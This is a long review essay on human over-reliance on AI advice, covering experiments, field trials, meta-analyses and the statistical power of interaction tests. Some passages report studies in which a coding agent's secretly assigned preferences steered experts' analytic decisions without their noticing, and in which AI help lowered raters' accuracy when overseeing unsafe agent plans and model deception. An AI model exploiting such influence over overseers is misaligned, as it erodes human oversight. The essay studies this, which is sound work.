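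The effort of correcting errors can also affect how much people rely on AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), *Bias in the Loop*, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

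In Biswas's simulation, agents check less when checking takes more effort. Here the extra effort came from disagreeing with the AI, so some participants may have noticed an error and accepted it to avoid the work. Counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish these participants from those who didn't notice the error.

Suppose, for illustration, that reviewing a suggestion takes 5 seconds and correcting a wrong one takes another 30. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who corrects every error needs 5.6 seconds per item on average. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer needs 11 seconds, and a colleague who accepts every suggestion will get through more than twice as many items. Reviewers are therefore more tempted to ignore errors when the AI is less accurate, at least where their employer tracks the number of items completed but not the number of mistakes.

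### Rare errors and skewed systems

How often a warning is right depends on how common the problem is and how good the system is. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram test that catches 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of the women it flags have it. If half had cancer, which is closer to the mix in many reader studies, the figure would be 89%.

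The change is just as large among the women the test clears. If half of the women had cancer, 18% of those cleared would have it, so a reader who checked them would soon find a case. If 1% had cancer, about one in 450 of those cleared would have it. A reader in a study with many cancers would get plenty of practice at catching the test's misses, but would also learn to trust its warnings far more than is justified in ordinary screening.

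An AI can have the wrong base rate built in. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 laypeople decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They used one version of the AI trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. This problem, called class imbalance, tends to make the AI diagnose dengue too often.

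The skewed version made it harder for participants to rely on the advice only when it was right. With the balanced version, their reliance became more appropriate over time. The researchers also found that class imbalance and base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common each disease is, reinforced each other. Someone who already treats dengue as about as likely as a cold has little reason to doubt frequent diagnoses of dengue.

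After registering their plans, the researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could also change the answers people gave before seeing its advice. The two reliance ratios, RAIR and RSR, treat this first answer as what the person would have decided unaided, so they will miss part of the AI's effect if its tendencies have already influenced that answer. Class imbalance also tends to lower accuracy, so the pattern of errors may not explain all the harm.

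### Hard questions and the option not to answer

People at work can often say that they don't know, whereas most experiments require an answer. Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. Online text rarely mentions such details, so the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up a wrong answer.

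Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. When they could ask AI for advice, they declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results as shares of all questions.

| How people got advice | Incentive | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
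|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, incentive explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, incentive explained once | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, reminder at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, reminder at each question | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically, reminder at each question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Shown automatically, reminder at each question | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

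The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have led them to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer some they would otherwise have skipped.

People with AI were also much more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI averaged 29.6 out of 100 and people with AI averaged 75.9 when there were no incentives. With incentives, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The film questions were hard enough that most people without AI doubted their answers, and a fluent answer from the AI removed much of that doubt.

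Incentives made people ask for advice less often, on 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4. They also raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, by 5 to 7 percentage points, but raised accuracy among people without AI in only one. One sentence in the paper reverses this result for the experiment with automatic advice, but the reported figures clearly support the version given here.

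The incentives did not make people nearly cautious enough. Answering paid off only when someone had at least an even chance of being right. In the experiment with advice on request and a reminder at each question, the averages imply that people lost about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it, so both groups would have done better to leave every question blank.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on how often people declined, but they found no significant interaction in any of the three experiments. Their test compared changes in percentage points. With the reminders, incentives multiplied the odds of declining by about 1.5 without AI (from 32% to 41%) and by about 4 with it (from 2% to 8%). Measured in odds, then, incentives had a larger effect on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction.

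The AI was set up to be almost always wrong, so people can't have become reluctant to say "I don't know" simply because it gave them the right answers. But participants didn't know how unreliable it was, and someone whose chatbot is usually right elsewhere could reasonably have trusted it.

The design also rules out measuring appropriate reliance, since there was almost no correct advice to accept. The experiments cannot show how the effects change with system accuracy, because accuracy never varied. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains untested whether people decline as rarely when advice is usually right. They also report that several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the losses in accuracy are not estimates for current assistants.

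### Help with judging AI outputs

When an AI system is right only some of the time, a study can measure both the benefit and the harm of relying on it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Many of the items were tasks that people might face when overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

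Some raters worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence. In a third arrangement, Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows accuracy without help, then with it. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the published differences and overall accuracy.

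| Form of help | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items on its own. If the gains and losses stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, its candidate answers would start to help once it was right about 69% of the time. Gemini, which was right on about 63%, would break even at about 56%. A small difference in system accuracy could therefore make candidate answers slightly useful instead of slightly harmful.

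Conditions were good for complementarity because unaided people and the models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Always choosing the better of the raters' answer and Sonnet's would have given 78% accuracy. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60). Raters who had help made more of the same mistakes as the model, which removed much of this advantage.

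The candidate answers often included a right one that raters didn't choose. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% on the items about alignment and values, which is worse than picking at random. The raters couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so they probably found the wrong one more convincing.

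Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between conditions as observational, so differences between the raters or in how the researchers collected the ratings could explain some of the change. The model versions that gave help also couldn't search the web, while those that set the benchmark on two factual datasets could. Raters therefore didn't always see wrong advice on the items the benchmark model got wrong. Accuracy on one of these datasets fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers.

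The researchers also left out datasets that were too easy for the models. If a model is right 95% of the time, even a large drop in raters' accuracy on the cases it gets wrong would barely affect their overall accuracy, but it could still matter a great deal if those errors were dangerous. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller tasks. Their accuracy rose on safe plans.

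Choosing afterwards between the human's answer and the model's did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and forms of help. Even with the best-performing rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Raters who worked on Gemini's smaller tasks were also more confident, so a rule based on raters' confidence chose their answers more often.

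### Delegating a whole task to an agent

An AI agent can carry out many steps before a person reviews its work, so the person has much more to check at once. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The participants used a coding agent and thought aloud as they worked. The task came from a real hiring assessment that had given applicants several days to complete it without AI.

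The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure, for instance from signs of disengagement. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used as predictors. The resulting model could be over 90% accurate and still provide no information about who would leave, because it only reproduced the rule used to define the measure.

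The researchers scored how complete each notebook was and how valid the steps in it were:

| How participants planned the work | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the task description | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 18% | 65% |

People who stayed more involved produced less complete notebooks (a correlation of −0.59) but understood the work better (0.73). The abstract also says that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the results don't establish this. The seven participants with the best understanding scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that was not significant.

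The scoring may also favour unfinished work. The researchers didn't score steps that a participant never reached, so someone who hadn't trained a model couldn't lose marks for a circular one. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 made the circular error (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices), and none of the 11 noticed. Expertise seems to have given little protection against this mistake, though the numbers are very small.

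Experts understood their work better on average (51% against 22%), but three of the eight scored zero. One of them handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The self-rated measure of expertise included how often people did such work with AI, and people who scored higher on it tended to trust AI more, so the "experts" were partly people who were used to delegating.

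People who were more comfortable delegating to the AI tended to be more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Seven of the 12 delegated more than they had said they would, and none delegated less.

Some errors would have been hard to catch even without an agent. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis on a related subject. Most noticed problems that were plain from the text, such as the exclusion of people who hadn't adopted a tool. Nobody noticed that the analysis's interpretation didn't fit the near-zero correlations it reported. Finding that error required checking the interpretation against the numbers, which takes longer than reading the text.

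General experience with agents may not help much either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on tasks that sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved the defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The researchers randomised which tasks came in which round, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to easier tasks and may reflect practice. But people who reported more experience with agents were no better at resolving defects, much as radiologists' experience with AI tools didn't predict how much they benefited.

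Task expertise seems to help more in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and found that people with expertise in the subject succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily. These people chose their own tasks, so they may also have chosen ones that suited the agent better.

Delegating work to AI can also affect how much expertise people bring to later tasks. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations and not to do the work for them. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

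### Expert decisions without a right answer

Researchers can't measure over-reliance when two answers are equally defensible, because neither counts as wrong. They can still measure the AI's influence by varying which answer it favours. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic Fellows Program trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what.

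Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate whether an advice service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended whether to expand it or close it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions they faced:

| Decision | Two defensible options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
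| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels, or compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally |
| What to recommend | Close the service, or expand it |

Without participants knowing, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

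Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Switching the agent's preference changed the share of people who chose a given option by 72 percentage points, so the agent's randomly assigned preference determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice whichever option the agent preferred, and that choice matched the agent's half of the time.

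The agent also influenced participants who had already taken a side. They were 53 points more likely to switch if it argued against them than if it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of expertise.

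The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent argued for a recommendation, its share rose by 17 percentage points, but the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.069). The agent may also have influenced many recommendations indirectly, because choosing a different measure or set of farms can change the estimated benefit. Preferences on these analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers registered their main plans only after 17 people had started, as KIberblick notes.

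Herdagdelen and colleagues found that participants could usually recall what they had decided, and that over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Repeating a good argument isn't evidence of carelessness, and some people were probably persuaded for sound reasons. But the agent was randomly assigned a choice to argue for, and participants would have heard equally good reasons for the opposite choice if it had been assigned that one.

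The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that had right answers. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The median times were 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. The coin flips determined the agents' preferences but not who had an agent, so this comparison is less well supported than the main result. If it is roughly right, it would be sensible for most people to use the agent for the coding and statistics. They would then also see its preferences at each decision, so they would find it hard to avoid this influence just by being careful about accuracy.

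Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) treats the result as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work. Following the agent on any one decision did no identifiable harm, unlike in the medical studies, where a reader had to resist wrong advice to reach the right diagnosis. The risk is greater across many analyses, because thousands of analysts using the same agent could agree with one another only because the agent tends to choose one method.

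### Consultants and developers in the field

An early field experiment showed how much the effect of AI can depend on the task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. Those who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

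The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The problem was fairly easy for people but hard for the AI, so relying on GPT-4 could lead many consultants to get it wrong when they would have solved it on their own. Consultants who had received a short training on using GPT-4 did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the training, so a little familiarity with AI didn't protect them and may have made them more willing to use it.

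GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the boundary between the two kinds of task has moved a long way since 2023. The experiment still shows that an AI can help people on one task and hinder the same people on another, with no obvious sign of which task is which.

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe a later trial at the same firm, Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants received access to ChatGPT and training in using it for data science tasks outside their own skills. ChatGPT couldn't solve these tasks alone. Among the 573 participants, those with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks than those without it, but didn't reach the level of expert data scientists.

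Afterwards, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were no better at answering technical questions without it, so their improvement came from having the tool rather than from new task expertise. That would make it hard for them to notice if the tool later gave them a bad analysis, although the trial didn't test this.

The nonprofit research organisation METR followed 16 developers on 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

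The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers said they knew best. This fits the general pattern that people with more task expertise have less to gain from AI, since a developer who already knows which line to change can lose time writing a prompt and reading the reply. But the developers were also using early-2025 tools on large, mature projects with high standards, which were hard for those tools. The trial measured time, not over-reliance, and even developers who rejected poor suggestions spent time reading them.

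Unlike its original trial, METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, estimated that developers worked faster with AI. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include a slowdown, but METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which they expected AI to help most were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data.

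## What pooled analyses show and where study designs fall short

A single experiment usually covers one task, one AI and one kind of participant. Meta-analyses combine many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely and to look for conditions that change it. They show fairly clearly whether AI helps people, but provide much less evidence on how accuracy, difficulty and familiarity combine.

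### Joint performance across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which provided 370 comparisons.

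To combine different measures, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The table gives the average g for people working with AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiments | Compared with the person alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
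| AI better alone | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better alone | Same comparison | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

AI usually improved people's performance, but on average a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI.

One of the included studies used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If the person and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People using the AI came much closer to that limit on the birds.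 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Joint performance also depends on who makes the final decision. In more than 95% of the systems, this was the person, who could fall back on their own answer. A person who is better than the AI can match the better of the two by keeping their own answers, but one who is worse has to override the AI selectively to avoid doing worse than the AI alone.

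In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI advantage prevents complementarity because people correct the AI less. This may be partly because a better AI leaves fewer cases in which it is wrong and the person is right, so even an alert person has less to correct.

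The average of −0.23 against the better of the person and the AI may be a little too pessimistic. When the two are about equally good, chance partly determines which scores higher, so using the higher score as the baseline sets it slightly too high. The average gain of +0.64 over people alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers mostly publish successes. The results also varied greatly, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two.

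### Later analyses

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results. By October 2026, they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

The averages were similar to those from 2024. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to −0.20, which was still significant. The −0.35 average came from only 171 comparisons because few of the studies tested the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to run that test when the AI can do the whole task well, which would make people working with AI look worse in this comparison.

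The most encouraging result in the 2024 analysis was that people who were better than the AI performed better with it than alone (+0.46). The 2026 analysis doesn't clearly repeat this result. It reports that people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, complementarity may therefore be harder to achieve with generative AI, or it may depend on the tasks researchers chose.

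*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer studies in *AutoAnalysis* show the shortfall again, which suggests that it was not disappearing. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing, although they share authors and a statistical method. A separate AI agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the data from 30 papers, which is a small check for an analysis of 420.

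Both analyses tested possible influences one at a time, which can hide interactions. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to joint performance. In Berger and colleagues' re-analysis of the same studies, people who got explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.31), while those who got both tended to do better (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48). The second figure is very uncertain because only 24 comparisons included both, but an effect that depends on feedback could easily disappear in an overall average.

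### An earlier review of automation bias

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched 13,821 papers for evidence that people rely too much on automated advice, and included 74 in their review. Goddard (2012) gives more detail on these papers in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. They date from 1993 to 2009 and mostly concern healthcare and aviation.

Goddard combined four healthcare studies, three on heart tracings and one on drug orders. Clinicians made an error in 231 of 427 opportunities (54%) with a faulty aid, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so the faulty aid raised the risk of error by about a quarter. As with the tutors who judged messages of praise, most of the errors made with the aid would probably have happened without it.

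In four other studies, clinicians abandoned a right answer after consulting a system in 6% to 11% of cases. These rates look low partly because clinicians often did not have a right answer at first. In Westbrook's study, they were initially right in 29% of cases and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7%. They lost about a quarter of their right answers, even though their overall accuracy rose to 50%.

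Goddard's review found mixed evidence on experience and difficulty. Inexperienced people often relied too much on aids but could also gain the most from them. Several papers linked complex tasks or heavy workloads to greater reliance, but Xu (2007) found that people performed better on harder trials, perhaps because they inspected the data more closely. The review mostly treats these influences separately, so it can't show how they combine.

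### Why differences between studies are not interactions

Interactions are hard to identify by comparing studies of experts with studies of novices, because the task and the AI's error rate often change along with the participants. One study may give radiologists mammograms and a simulated AI that is wrong 30% of the time, while another gives crowd workers hotel reviews and a real classifier. Any of these differences could explain a difference in over-reliance.

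To test whether expertise changes the effect of difficulty, researchers need results for both novices and experts on both easy and hard items. Suppose one study tests novices on easy items, another tests experts on hard items, and people follow 30% of wrong advice in both. The table shows three invented possibilities for the missing results.

| Possibility | Novices, easy | Novices, hard | Experts, easy | Experts, hard |
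|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variable matters | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The two effects cancel out | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Difficulty affects only novices | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The two studies fit all three possibilities equally well, and more studies of the same two kinds would not show which is correct. Adding system accuracy as a third variable raises the number of combinations to eight.

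Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that interactions existed in their data but had too few studies to detect them. *AutoAnalysis* has about five times as many comparisons but warns that features of people, tasks and ways of working still overlap too much to separate their effects. Statistical adjustment can't make up for combinations of these features that no study has tested.

### How many people an interaction test needs

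Researchers can avoid this problem by testing every combination in one experiment, but this requires many participants. Suppose each variable has two levels, and N people, split equally among the groups, each give one result with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n results has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between two averages has a variance equal to the sum of theirs.

A main effect is a variable's average effect across the levels of the others. It compares two halves of the sample, so its standard error is:

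SE = √[2σ² / (N/2)] = 2σ/√N

A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, so it uses four groups of N/4 people:

SE = √[4σ² / (N/4)] = 4σ/√N

A three-way interaction is a difference between two two-way interactions, so it uses eight groups of N/8:

SE = √[8σ² / (N/8)] = 8σ/√N

The standard error doubles from a main effect to a two-way interaction, and doubles again for a three-way interaction. Because halving the standard error takes four times as many people, detecting a two-way interaction as large as a main effect takes four times the sample, and detecting a three-way interaction of that size takes 16 times. If the three-way interaction is only half as large, it takes 64 times the sample.

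The next table assumes that each person makes one relevant decision and that people follow about half of the wrong advice (σ = 0.5). It also assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of a significant result, which requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The average sample in Raees and Papangelis's review was 309 people.

| Effect | People needed to detect 10 points | Smallest effect 309 people can detect |
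|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 784 | 16 points |
| Two-way interaction | 3,136 | 32 points |
| Three-way interaction | 12,544 | 64 points |

A three-way interaction of 64 points would be very large. It would occur, for example, if greater task difficulty raised novices' over-reliance by 32 points more than experts' with one AI, and by 32 points less with another.

Studies could detect smaller effects if each person made more decisions. With ten relevant decisions each, and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, 309 people could detect effects of about 8, 17 and 34 points. Giving everyone both easy and hard items would help further, because researchers could compare each person's decisions on the two. But researchers can observe over-reliance only when the AI's advice is wrong, and some measures also require the person's first answer to be right. If the AI is wrong on 30%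 of items and people's first answers are right on 60% of those, each person needs about 56 items to make ten relevant decisions.

A three-way interaction would be hard to detect even with Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 people. Its roughly 10,000 suitable rounds would be enough to detect an interaction of about 11 points if the groups were equal and the rounds independent. But very few respondents knew much about AI, and each person contributed several rounds, so the interaction would have to be larger to be detected.

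Small samples also exaggerate the size of the interactions that reach significance. With 309 people and one decision each, a three-way interaction is significant only if the estimate is at least 45 points. If the true value were 10 points, any significant estimate would be at least 4.5 times the true size. A nonsignificant result would be very weak evidence for or against an interaction.

### Difficulty and expertise often go unmeasured

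Many studies can't contribute to such a test because they don't measure the variables. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay users or crowd workers, and that 45% used tasks that didn't match participants' expertise. Studies that included people's skill with AI mostly used self-ratings.

The review says that researchers often don't consider task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance. It doesn't report how many studies measured difficulty, but its summary of influences cites only two studies for it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of the studies it tabulated reported task complexity. It also notes that researchers often define complexity by the number of variables in a dataset, such as four, eight or twelve. A problem with twelve variables can still be easy if one of them is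 enough to answer it, so counting variables is a poor substitute for measuring how often people get the problem wrong without help.

### How the same data can give different verdicts

Studies also measure reliance in different ways, and the choice of measure can favour different systems even when the data are identical. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions alone and then see advice from an AI that is right on 70. People's initial answers and the AI's advice are both right on 45 decisions and both wrong on 15. Only the AI is right on 25, and only the person is right on the remaining 15.

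With interface A, people accept 10 of the 25 corrections and follow 1 of the 15 pieces of wrong advice that contradict a right answer. With interface B, they accept 18 of the corrections and follow 12 of the pieces of wrong advice.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI's | 71% | 90% |
| Disagreements in which the person switched | 27.5% | 75% |
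| Correct advice accepted after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 40% | 72% |
| Wrong advice rejected after a right first answer (RSR) | 93% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 66% |

Interface B gets people to use the AI more, but interface A leads to more correct answers. Both raise accuracy above the 60% that people achieve alone, but neither matches the AI's 70%, so a study would report success if it compared them only with unaided people and failure if it tested for complementarity.

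Over-reliance can refer to different measures. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the number of right answers people abandoned by all initial disagreements with the AI, which gives 2.5% for interface A (1 of 40). Dividing by only the disagreements in which the AI was wrong gives 7% (1 of 15). Including mistakes people also made alone, and dividing by all cases of wrong advice, gives 53% (16 of 30).

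Studies can avoid some of this confusion by recording whether the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi use the eight possible combinations of right and wrong to define when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the pair beats the AI only when people keep more right answers against wrong advice than wrong answers against right advice. With interface A, people keep 14 such right answers and 15 such wrong ones, so the pair finishes one point behind the AI.

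Which interface is better also depends on the system's accuracy. If people responded to right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, B would lead to more right answers when the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Researchers who tested both interfaces with a 70% accurate AI could recommend the wrong one for a hospital whose system is 95% accurate.

### Which way common designs bias the results

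Errors are often more common in experiments than in deployed systems, because researchers need enough of them to study. The higher error rate favours cautious people and interfaces, as in the example above, and overstates how many mistakes the AI would cause in ordinary use. But it probably understates how likely people are to follow each wrong suggestion, at least if they can notice the errors. Goddard describes studies in which people became more complacent with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable. For example, people might follow 30% of wrong advice when 30% of the advice is wrong, and 60% when only 2% is wrong. They would then follow wrong advice in nine of every 100 decisions with the less accurate system and about one in 100 with the more accurate one, despite being twice as likely to follow each of the latter's errors.

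Researchers also often fix the AI's accuracy by choosing the items or simulating the advice, as seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The effect on over-reliance is hard to predict, because artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Sánchez notes that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were using what they believed was a new AI product, rather than a deployed tool. The first ten suggestions in that experiment were correct, which probably increased over-reliance. Keeping accuracy the same on easy and hard items may also increase over-reliance when items are hard.

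Ceiling effects make AI seem less useful on easy items. Someone who is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points, however well they use the advice. This can make the benefit of AI appear to depend on task difficulty or expertise, although the limited gain is real if the aim is to count errors avoided. Hedges' g can instead make gains on easy items look larger. If scores on a 20-item test vary only by chance, a gain of two percentage points is a g of about 0.41 for people who are right 95% of the time and 0.18 for people who are right 60% of the time. Pooled analyses may therefore overstate small gains on easy tasks.

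Studies of older, weaker AI overstate how much people would contribute alongside current systems and understate how much AI can improve on unaided performance. Many of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used simple statistical models or early language models such as BERT, and *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear. It is unknown whether stronger systems increase or reduce over-reliance. They make fewer errors on the same tasks, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people may check less because the system is usually right.
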